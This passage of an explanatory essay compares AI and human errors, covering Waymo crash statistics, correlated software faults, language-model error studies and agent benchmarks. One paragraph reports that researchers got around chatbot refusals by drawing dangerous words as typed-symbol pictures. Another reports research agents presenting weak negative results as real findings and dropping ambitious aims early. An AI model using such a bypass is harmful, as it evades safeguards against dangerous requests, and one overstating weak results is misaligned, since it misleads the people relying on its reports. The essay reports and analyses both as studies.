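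Two of their simpler counts are more useful for comparing errors. Inattention or poor driving behaviour played a part in 19.8 percent of the human drivers' crashes and 1.8 percent of the automated group's. About 5 percent of the automated group's crashes happened in roadworks or around an earlier incident, compared with 1.3 percent for human drivers. These are shares of crashes too, so they don't prove that roadworks are more dangerous for automated cars than for people, but the roadworks figures fit Waymo's later trouble with cones and closures.

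### One fault in every copy

Two fleets with the same number of crashes per mile could have errors spread very differently over time. Suppose 1,000 people drive past a closed lane each night, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering it by mistake. If they err independently, about one will do so on an average night, and the chance that ten or more will is about one in nine million. Now suppose 1,000 cars share software with a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, which occur on one night in 1,000. The average is still one error a night, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same night, about once every three years.

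This is a correlated failure, which a rate per mile does not reflect. A city can cope with one stalled car far more easily than with hundreds, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

People's errors can be correlated too. One train driver after another missed the badly placed railway signals, and many people drink on New Year's Eve. But people usually share only the situation, and bring different habits and experience to it. A driver who knows the line well may look twice for a signal that is easy to miss. Two robotaxis with the same software don't differ in this way.

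Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. A driver who learns from mistakenly passing a school bus improves only her own driving, whereas Waymo can correct its whole fleet with a software update. An update can spread a new fault just as quickly, so it is safer to update and monitor a few cars before updating the rest.

Copies of a chatbot share faults less exactly, because the software picks words partly at random. But if a model was never given the shop's policy, none of its copies will have it, so their errors will still cluster around the same questions.

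### No tiredness

People get worse at a task as they tire or grow bored. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that casinos rotate their dealers for this reason. A robotaxi can apply the same rules at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, and a chatbot doesn't become careless because a hundred customers have already asked the same question.

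Machines can still deteriorate during use, for example when dirt builds up on a camera. Schneier and Sanders note that some language models retrieve facts less well from the middle of a long document than from its beginning or end. This resembles a person's attention wandering, but the cause is the length of the text, and a rest wouldn't help.

Because a model doesn't lose patience, one proposal is to ask it the same question several times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This reduces occasional errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a developer asks it five times and takes the majority answer. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right only about 32 percent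 of the time.

### Whether models fail where people do

Schneier and Sanders argue that the oddest thing about language models is where they go wrong. People's errors tend to cluster at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They write that a model might be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, its success on hard questions would be weak evidence that it will get easy ones right.

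This is a good description of human mistakes that come from lack of knowledge, but it ignores slips. The Welsh bus driver knew how tall a double-decker is. Reason points out that slips come with skill, because they happen in familiar tasks that people can do without thinking. People do make absurd errors at things they find easy, and we can understand these errors because we know about habit and distraction.

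Experimental results are more mixed than the essay's account. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday events, each with a blank to fill in from two options. In one description, a pot of soup is on the stove, someone turns the stove on, and the soup gets warmer. Nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both people and models often choose "warmer". Their answers seem to depend more on the familiar link between stoves and heat than on where the soup is.

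People answered 71 percent of the items correctly on average. The model whose answers best matched theirs, the fairly small Gemma 4 12B, got 61 percent. Its performance had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across question categories, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got an item wrong often repeated the error when they saw the item again, and some defended their wrong answers.

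Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models and found that some artificial neurons responded to the particular things in a scene, such as soup, while others responded to its abstract structure. Interfering with the first kind reduced the models' resemblance to people more than interfering with the second. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on matching patterns. Reason had also called human beings "furious pattern matchers". The causal evidence covers only the models, though, because nobody could interfere with the participants' neurons in the same way.

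Other tests have found that people and models make similar errors. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 52 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), researchers sorted the errors on 56 reasoning tasks that people and models had each failed at least once. The models' errors fell into the same broad categories as people's, in similar proportions, but the order of the material affected the models less consistently than it affected people.

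Memory tests show larger differences. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), when people failed to repeat a string of digits, 55 percent of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87 percent of the models' in one set-up. The models typically reproduced the whole string with a digit or two changed in the middle. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next wrong 71 percent of the time, and the models 56 percent. The human errors were therefore more clustered, which supports Schneier and Sanders on a small scale. But in another set-up, the models tended to cut the string short, and they got the next digit wrong 94 percent of the time after an error, so the amount of clustering depends on how the developer handles the model's memory.

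An average score can hide such differences. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 tests that psychologists use on people. In one, participants must say whether each item in a sequence matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Both people and models tended to wrongly report a match when an item matched one at a nearby position instead. But models also reported matches for items that matched nothing, at a rate about 26 percentage points higher than people's. Larger models were not consistently more human-like.

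*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that models' patterns of errors on six chart-reading tests were reliably distinguishable from people's. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that such differences can exist than that current models show them.

Together, the experiments suggest that models resemble people most when a question depends on everyday associations or common misconceptions, which appear often in their training text, and less when the task depends on how a mind or a program stores and retrieves information. So it is too strong to say that models' errors are random, although they do fail at some things that people find easy.

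More accurate models may also err in less human ways. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered 90 percent of the items correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87 percent, well above the human average, but their answers resembled people's less. If a model no longer makes the errors people expect, its remaining errors may be where a person wouldn't think to check.

How hard a driving task is for people is also a poor guide to whether a self-driving car will fail at it. Watching every direction at a busy intersection is tiring for a driver, yet Waymo's cars have almost eliminated injury crashes there. Few sober drivers would mistake a line of cones for an open lane, but some of Waymo's cars did. Delivery robots are a less clear case, because people also walk into clean glass and a human operator caused one of the two Chicago shelter crashes.

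### Small changes of wording

Schneier and Sanders warn against treating sensitivity to wording as purely a machine weakness, because the phrasing of an opinion poll can greatly change people's answers. Irrelevant details also affected Studdiford and Lupyan's human participants. If Chicago is north of Ali and he turns around, Chicago is still north of him, and the same is true of a painting in a room. Yet people did somewhat better when the landmark was distant, with 64 percent correct compared with 58 percent for nearby objects, and Gemma also did better with distant landmarks.

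Some changes to the form of a request affect only the machine. Chatbots refuse certain dangerous requests, and people have got round this by pretending to be someone else or saying they were joking, which also works on human employees. But one group of researchers succeeded by spelling out the dangerous words as pictures made of typed symbols. A person who could read the pictures would still refuse the request. The model evidently extracted the meaning well enough to answer, but its training to refuse didn't carry over to the new form.

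Machine errors are harder to test for than human errors. An employer who hears a new clerk explain the refund policy correctly can assume that the clerk will recognise a complaint written in capital letters. A chatbot's developer has to test whether the chatbot will, and also has to test it with misspellings, other languages and anything else that changes the form of a request without changing its meaning.

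### Confidence near the point of failure

People who are bad at calculus will often say so, but Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model sounds as sure of a falsehood as of a fact. *CogBattery* supports a weaker version of this claim. When the models stated their confidence in words, it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's confidence did, but the probabilities the models gave to their tokens did so about as well as people's confidence. In a test that let them bet more when they were surer of an answer, most models always placed the same bet.

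A model's token probabilities can indicate which answers are uncertain, but that uncertainty often doesn't show in the text a customer reads. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and describes itself as "very confident" every time. An employee who has time to check 30 answers can only pick them at random, and will find about 6 of the errors. If she can use the token probabilities to pick the 30 least certain answers, she might find 15. The company has to build this check into its system, because the customer usually sees only the text.

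People's confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether they're right either. The bus driver had no doubts as he approached the bridge, and the participants who defended their wrong answers about soup were presumably sure of them. A slip feels like doing the right thing until something goes wrong. People differ most from machines in this respect on questions at the edge of their knowledge, where they hesitate and a chatbot may not.

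A robotaxi can request help from a remote worker when it is uncertain, but it doesn't always do so when it needs help. Waymo's cars sent more requests than the workers could handle during the blackout, yet some drove on at speed in closed freeway lanes. So Waymo also needs checks that don't depend on the car's own estimate of its uncertainty.

Schneier and Sanders propose two responses to odd errors. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, or they could build new checks for the errors that models make. The first approach would let companies reuse safeguards they already have, such as a second reader for important letters, but some mistakes would be harder to notice. A teacher who shares a misconception with students won't notice it in a model's answer, whereas almost anyone will notice a chatbot that recommends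 eating rocks.

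## Why reliability at one task is not general competence

Waymo's cars achieved their low injury rate on streets the company had chosen, at speeds it had set, and in conditions it had prepared them for. These limits help explain the cars' reliability, but they also make the rate a poor guide to how the cars would perform anywhere else.

### How a narrow domain helps

If a car only drives on streets that its company has mapped, its software has the locations of the lanes and traffic lights before each trip, and engineers can rehearse the same junctions in simulation as often as they like. A car that detects an obstacle late can often still stop in time at city speeds, but may not at freeway speeds. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 70 metres from 65. In many situations that the software can't handle, the car can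 stop and ask a remote worker for help, with only a short delay.

Waymo expanded where its cars drive in stages. As Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, it began expanding south from San Francisco in August 2024 and took more than a year to reach San Jose. Its first freeway passengers had opted in to new features, and the company said a car might take surface streets instead in heavy rain. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said its engineers had studied freeway hazards including construction, police activity, motorcyclists riding between lanes, animals and crashed vehicles, and had made sure the cars could handle them all. Within six months, some of the cars were driving into closed lanes, so the engineers' work on each type of hazard had not prepared the cars for every version of it.

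Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, warned at the time that miles driven at low speed don't necessarily predict how a car will perform at high speed. He also pointed out that Waymo changes its software often, so even its record on familiar streets comes partly from software it no longer uses.

### What a police officer's signal requires

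Salon's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* (2019) describes an officer directing traffic by hand as one of the unexpected situations that are hardest for automated cars. Waymo had just demonstrated a car that, at an intersection with dead traffic lights, detected that a light was missing and followed an officer's signals to stop and go. According to Digital Trends, Waymo had begun teaching its cars gestures in 2016, starting with cyclists' signals for turning and stopping.

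Recognising a police officer's gesture is only part of what a driver has to do. Self-driving cars have been able to read some police signals for years, but in May 2026 one lost track of an officer's order when he dropped out of view, and hit another vehicle.

A human driver who has never seen this officer or this intersection still knows that his order overrides the traffic light and lasts until he changes it. She can usually tell from his eyes whether he is waving at her or at the driver beside her. She can also guess why he is there, so if he is holding traffic for a funeral procession, she won't slip into a gap between the mourners' cars, even if he has turned his back. If she is still confused, she can lower her window and ask. She learned most of this outside a car, from a lifetime of dealing with people.

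Jones, a police speaker, told the Police Executive Research Forum that robotaxis in San Francisco had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". His motorcycle officers had stopped traffic at an intersection for a motorcade, and a Waymo stopped, then drove round an officer into the motorcade's lane. The software may have treated the order as complete once the car had stopped, or treated the motorcycle as an obstacle to pass. A human driver would realise that the officer was keeping the lane clear for somebody. Jones added that a person outside a Waymo can't hold a conversation through the vehicle, so the officer couldn't easily explain. His account is evidence that this mistake happens, but it doesn't establish how often.

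Duffy's *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles* mentions another case, in which a robotaxi drove its passengers through an armed police standoff. Most people would keep away from officers with their guns drawn even if no cone or sign closed the road.

Engineers can write a rule for each case after it happens, but a rule that is too simple causes new problems. A car that never passed a stationary police motorcycle would stay out of motorcades, but would also get stuck behind a motorcycle that an officer had parked and left. To apply the rule correctly, the software has to work out what the officer is doing.

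### Half the failures in a thousandth of the miles

A few unusual situations can have a large effect on a car's overall record. Suppose that 99.9 percent of a robotaxi's miles are ordinary, with one failure per million miles, and that 0.1 percent are unusual, with one failure per thousand. Over a million miles, the car should have

*ordinary: 999,000 × 1/1,000,000 = about 1 failure*

*unusual: 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 failure*

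Half of all failures come from a thousandth of the distance. The table shows what happens to the total when the company or the car's surroundings change:

| Change | Ordinary failures | Unusual failures | Total per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Engineers halve the ordinary failure rate | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Engineers eliminate ordinary failures | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The company avoids half the unusual miles | 1 | 0.5 | about 1.5 |
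| The car moves to a city with five times as many unusual miles | 1 | 5 | about 6 |

Halving the failure rate in ordinary driving removes a quarter of all failures, and even perfect ordinary driving removes only half. Avoiding half the unusual miles also removes a quarter, so Waymo has a reason to restrict where its cars go while engineers work on a repair. But if the company moves the same car and software to a city with more parades and roadworks, the car's failures could triple.

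The numbers are invented, and they don't reflect how much harm each failure does. A car stuck behind a parade would count as one failure, the same as a car that hits a pedestrian.

### Why rare events are hard to learn and to test

Engineers also have the least data on unusual driving situations. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this scarcity causes the "long-tail challenge", the seemingly endless supply of unlikely dangers that remains after millions of miles of testing. Dangerous events are rare, and each depends on a combination of many features, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other drivers. If a scene had only ten features and each could take five values, there would be nearly ten million combinations, so a large fleet could meet an unusual scene every day and seldom meet the same one twice.

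The paper also stated that automated vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's injury record has since made that claim out of date, at least for city streets. The paper's long-tail explanation could still be right, because a car can have a low average failure rate and keep failing in rare situations.

It is hard to train software to recognise danger because dangerous events are rare. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to predict "criticality", the probability that a safety-critical event will follow within a given time. They found that existing methods tend to be too cautious or to overlook dangers. Suppose, for example, that 100 of a million recorded moments are dangerous. A program that labels every moment safe will be right 99.99 percent of the time but will never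 detect a danger. Another program might catch 90 of the 100 dangers but also raise a false alarm in 1 percent of the safe moments, or about 10,000 times. Fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be genuine, and a car that braked for all of them would be frustrating to ride in and a risk to the drivers behind it.

Bai and colleagues propose training in stages, with dangerous events making up a larger share of the data at each stage. If the first stage discarded 99 percent of the safe moments in the example and kept all the dangerous ones, the share of dangerous moments would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which would make training at a later stage much easier. But an early stage might discard a dangerous moment because it looks ordinary.

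Testing has a similar problem. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that engineers can't formally prove that a car always behaves correctly, because nobody can fully define "correctly". For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that is correct depends on who else is at the intersection. The paper therefore replaces proof with a probability:

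*p = the probability that f(X) falls below a safety threshold*

Here *X* stands for the traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, and *f* measures safety, for instance by the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive. If a car is 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds.

If *p* is one in a million, engineers would need to simulate about a million ordinary drives to see one failure. They can instead make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. If sudden lane changes are 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, the engineers count each failure caused by a sudden lane change as a thousandth of a failure. This saves a lot of computing, but the estimate of *p* depends on what the engineers put into *X*. If they leave out motorcades, the estimate won't include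 any failures that motorcades would cause.

### Wide but uneven

A single language-model agent can draft a lease, repair a program and fill in a visa form, none of which a robotaxi can do. But it may fail at any of these tasks, and its developer often can't predict which.

The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks. To submit an expense claim in one of them, the agent must read the company's guidelines, collect receipts from email and a bank account, find an employee number in an old report, and notice a message that arrives during the task and changes the claim. Skilled people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task. In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5 percent on the original OSWorld, whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes.

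The agents could generally operate the software. They failed because they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through the task, or submitted work without checking it. They also guessed when they should have asked the simulated user that the researchers had provided to answer questions. Robotaxis avoid many failures by asking for help, but giving an agent that option does little if the agent doesn't use it.

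Some tasks also require an agent to notice that two sources disagree. In a talk that Snorkel AI published as *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's developers, described a task in which an agent has to buy two adjacent concert seats. The seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but the code behind the page shows that they aren't. An agent that relies on the chart will buy the wrong tickets even if it completes the purchase correctly.

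Claude Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the tasks and earned 54.8 percent in partial credit, which the benchmark awards for passing some of a task's checkpoints. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. If the agent had an independent 54.8 percent chance of passing each one, it would pass all 27 about once in 11 million tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks. Some concentration is expected because one missing receipt can cause several checkpoints to fail, but someone who expects the agent to do about half of any given task will still often be badly wrong.

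Models also have different strengths. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 percent on tasks requiring visual precision, compared with 43.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. On tasks where the agent had to stop and consult the user, Claude scored 52.0 percent and GPT-5.5 43.1 percent, though there were only six such tasks.

Later models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. Epoch AI counts a task as complete only when every checkpoint passes. On that measure, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, at 44.33 percent and 31.43 percent, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, warns that an August release of the test changed the tasks and the grading. That may partly explain the gap. Steel.dev also lists Anthropic's own figure of 41.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, on modified tasks. If these scores are roughly comparable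 with June's, the rate of full completion rose by at least half within months, and may have doubled. All of these agents still left more than half the tasks unfinished. OpenAI's figure of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra is partial credit on a subset of the tasks, so it can't be compared with the 20.6 percent.

### One model, two scores

OSWorld 2.0 mostly uses kinds of software and paperwork that models know from training. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. Each of its environments is a turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them.

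ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

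The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning at the maximum in both cases, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's features. Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features and reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

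Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and OpenAI's version is better for finding out what Astra can do with the tools its developer provides. The gap also shows that poor memory can easily look like poor understanding, because a model that works out a game's rules and then loses them will play as if it never understood the game. The Waymo car that lost the officer's order may have had a similar problem. If so, engineers could fix it without teaching the car anything about the police.

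Astra's result is strong evidence that language models can handle some things they have not seen before. With OpenAI's features, at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of the levels. But in these games the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each goal is fixed. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence. A player can also learn from a bad move with little harm, whereas a robotaxi can't safely learn what an officer's gesture means by trial and error.

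### Good engineering, poor research

Research is less well defined than a game because nobody can specify in advance what a good answer will look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results, since they had spent months on the same questions.

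The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them synthetic, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They sent drafts through dozens of rounds of automated review, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

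The difference probably has a lot to do with feedback. When a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again until the program runs. No message appears when a dataset is too small to support a conclusion, or when it is time to abandon an approach. But the automated reviews did provide some of this information, and the agents used it badly, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation.

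Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same faults. Newer models might do better. Still, anyone who had judged these agents by their programming skill would have greatly overestimated their research ability.

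### Whether the rare cases need general understanding

One view is that self-driving cars will keep failing in rare situations until they have something like a person's general understanding. There are too many such situations for a company to collect examples of each, so a car will sometimes have to work out what is happening. That requires knowledge from outside driving, such as why an officer would hold a lane open. If this view is right, more driving data will help less and less, because it doesn't contain that knowledge.

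The case is weaker for everyday dangers. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, even though they don't understand people the way a person does. Unusual scenes may also be made up mostly of familiar parts. A car that has learned to keep clear of a line of vehicles with flashing lights might stay out of a motorcade without having a concept of a motorcade.

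Others argue that broad training is already supplying the missing knowledge. A large share of the world's text and images includes many examples of parades, funerals and police standoffs, so a model trained on it can learn about them even if no test car has encountered one. Waymo's Gemini-based EMMA model was an early attempt to use such knowledge for driving, but a system that handles only a few camera frames at a time would have trouble keeping track of an officer who disappears behind a passing truck.

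In a more recent test, in November 2026, the company Artificial Analysis had nine general language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that each model got five practice runs at each of ten tasks before the company changed the room layout, the lighting and other details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It had launched on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages in their way, but none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

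The warehouse result supports the case for broad training, because the models coped with scenes they hadn't practised in. The support is limited, since packages don't move into a robot's path on their own. The failures suggest that knowing about an object and handling it are separate abilities. In a further experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once, although they could presumably explain what "fragile" means.

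Some failures may come from the connection between a model and the machine it controls. In a Robocurve experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra or a later version of it stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. After researchers changed the control software but not the model, it succeeded in all 10.

An experiment on driving could test the two views more directly. Engineers could remove every motorcade from their driving data, then train one system on the remaining data alone and another by adding the same data to a general model. If the second system handled motorcades much better in simulation, broad training would be supplying something that the driving data lacked. This wouldn't prove that the system understood motorcades as people do, but on the road it would matter more whether the system kept out of their way.

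A company also doesn't need a car that can interpret every situation, because remote workers can do so when the car stops and requests help. They can't help if the car misidentifies a closed lane as open and doesn't send a request.

A general model that replaced the driving software would have far more information about funerals and police officers, but it might perform unevenly, as language-model agents do, at junctions that the present software handles well. A developer could limit that risk by using the general model to interpret strange scenes while the existing planner keeps control of the car. The developer would then have to decide how much weight the planner should give to interpretations it cannot check.

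## Whether failure rates will fall as techniques improve

Some failures have become rarer as techniques have improved. Waymo reports far fewer crashes per mile than it did in 2023, and newer language-model agents break fewer of their rules. Other failures are about as common as before. Companies also tend to use improvements to take on harder work, so a system can get better without failing less often.

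### Waymo's lead over human drivers

Waymo updates its comparison with human drivers every few months. When Waymo (2026) published the results to the end of March, it stressed how consistent they were with earlier ones, and the next edition was much the same:

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Reduction in injury crashes | Reduction in serious-injury crashes | Waymo's serious-injury crashes | Expected from human drivers |
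|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% | 92% | 3 | 38 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 82% | 94% | 3 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% | 95% | 3 | 58 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says its cars avoided. The reduction in serious-injury crashes grew because Waymo's count stayed at three over the miles added since December, while the number expected from human drivers rose by about 20.

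This is strong evidence that the cars are still much safer than people in this respect, but weak evidence that they have improved. At their earlier rate of three crashes in 170.7 million miles, they would have been expected to have about 1.77 in the next 100.6 million, and the chance of having none is *e*^(−1.77), or 17 percent. The newest count may also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

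Injury crashes of all kinds are common enough to say more. Each edition covers every mile since the service began, so recent changes have little effect on the totals. Subtracting the December edition from the June one isolates the newest miles. Waymo's rates and mileages imply 122 injury crashes up to December and 183 up to June. About seven of the extra crashes happened in Atlanta, which the December edition left out. The other four cities had

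*(183 − 122 − 7) / 92.0 million miles = 0.59 injury crashes per million miles*

compared with 0.71 up to December, a fall of about a sixth. If nothing had really changed, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in four.

The human benchmark for the newest miles also fell, however. It depends on where the cars drive, and the same subtraction gives it for each city:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo, to December | Waymo, newest miles | Human benchmark, to December | Human benchmark, newest miles |
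|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.77 | 0.48 | 7.47 | 5.30 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 3.34 | 3.16 |

Waymo's crashes per mile fell in all four cities. Apart from Austin, where the sample is small, they fell most in the Bay Area, where the human benchmark fell too. Waymo joined up its service area there in early 2026, and more of its miles now probably come from places where people also crash less. Across the four cities, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark both before December and in the newest miles. Unless Waymo changed how it calculates the benchmark between editions, easier streets could explain nearly all of the fall in its crash rate.

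Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle didn't become rarer either. The same four cities had 48 up to December, or 0.28 per million miles, and about 29 in the miles driven since, or 0.32 per million. That difference is also small enough to be chance. Over these six months, Waymo kept a very large lead over human drivers, with no clear sign that the lead grew.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers may have grown between two earlier insurance studies it did with Swiss Re. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer.

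The lead may now be hard to extend, because other drivers cause so many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone crashed into a moving one. If better software had prevented the remaining six and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen by only 8 percent.

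Software could prevent some of the other 72 by choosing a safer place to stop or braking less abruptly. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane because it couldn't continue. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. People were driving both the SUV and the pickup, but better routing of the Waymo would have prevented the crash.

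### More crashes at a lower rate

A company's total crashes can rise while its crash rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. Yet Waymo's overall rate fell from about 57 reported crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. If the rate halves while the distance driven grows sixfold, for example, the number of crashes triples.

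Of the 186 Waymo crashes in the county in 2026, just over 80 percent caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1 percent caused a suspected serious injury. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of the crashes.

The fall from 57 to six looks larger than it was because the reporting rules changed. In 2025, NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, explains that companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits an automated one if it causes less than $1,000 of damage and has no other serious consequence. Stationary cars are especially likely to be hit in this way. The threshold doesn't affect the injury comparison, because companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury.

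Waymo's mileage allows a rough check for Los Angeles alone. There were 288 crashes there in 2024 and 2025, and the cars had covered 37.9 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. That is 7.6 crashes per million miles, or slightly more without the miles before 2024. Dividing the 186 crashes of 2026 by the 29.2 million miles driven from January to June gives 6.4, but the true rate is lower because that mileage leaves out driving after June. The rate has therefore probably fallen in Los Angeles too, but by much less than nine-tenths over this shorter period, and the new reporting rule may account for some of the drop.

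Even with this rising total, the city may have fewer crashes than it would without Waymo, because some robotaxi trips replace trips in human-driven cars. At Waymo's rates, human-driven cars have about 5.6 times (3.77 / 0.67) as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. Robotaxis would therefore add to a city's injury crashes only if they drove more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. They drive some extra miles, because they travel empty between passengers and because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, but probably not that many.

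Nobody can yet do these sums for delivery robots, because the public record of their miles and collisions is too incomplete.

### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

A language-model agent's average success rate can rise while the agent remains unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested how far reliability has improved along with average success in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They gave the models two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline's agent for refunds, changes and cancellations. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

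Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so most of the remaining variation came from tiny rounding differences and the load on the company's servers. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures, and changes to the data format. Each agent rated its own confidence when it finished, and a language model checked whether it had broken any rules.

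From these runs they calculated 12 measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changes, predictability and safety. The main measure of consistency looks at whether an agent gets the same result each time. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

*consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²*

An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that always completes the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, because *p*, its chance of success, is either 1 or 0 for each task. Both agents average 80 percent success, but a company can plan around the second agent's failures, as it can with a delivery robot that fails only at glass shelters.

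Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, and the pattern differed between the four groups:

- *Safety* improved noticeably. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the violations that remained were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.
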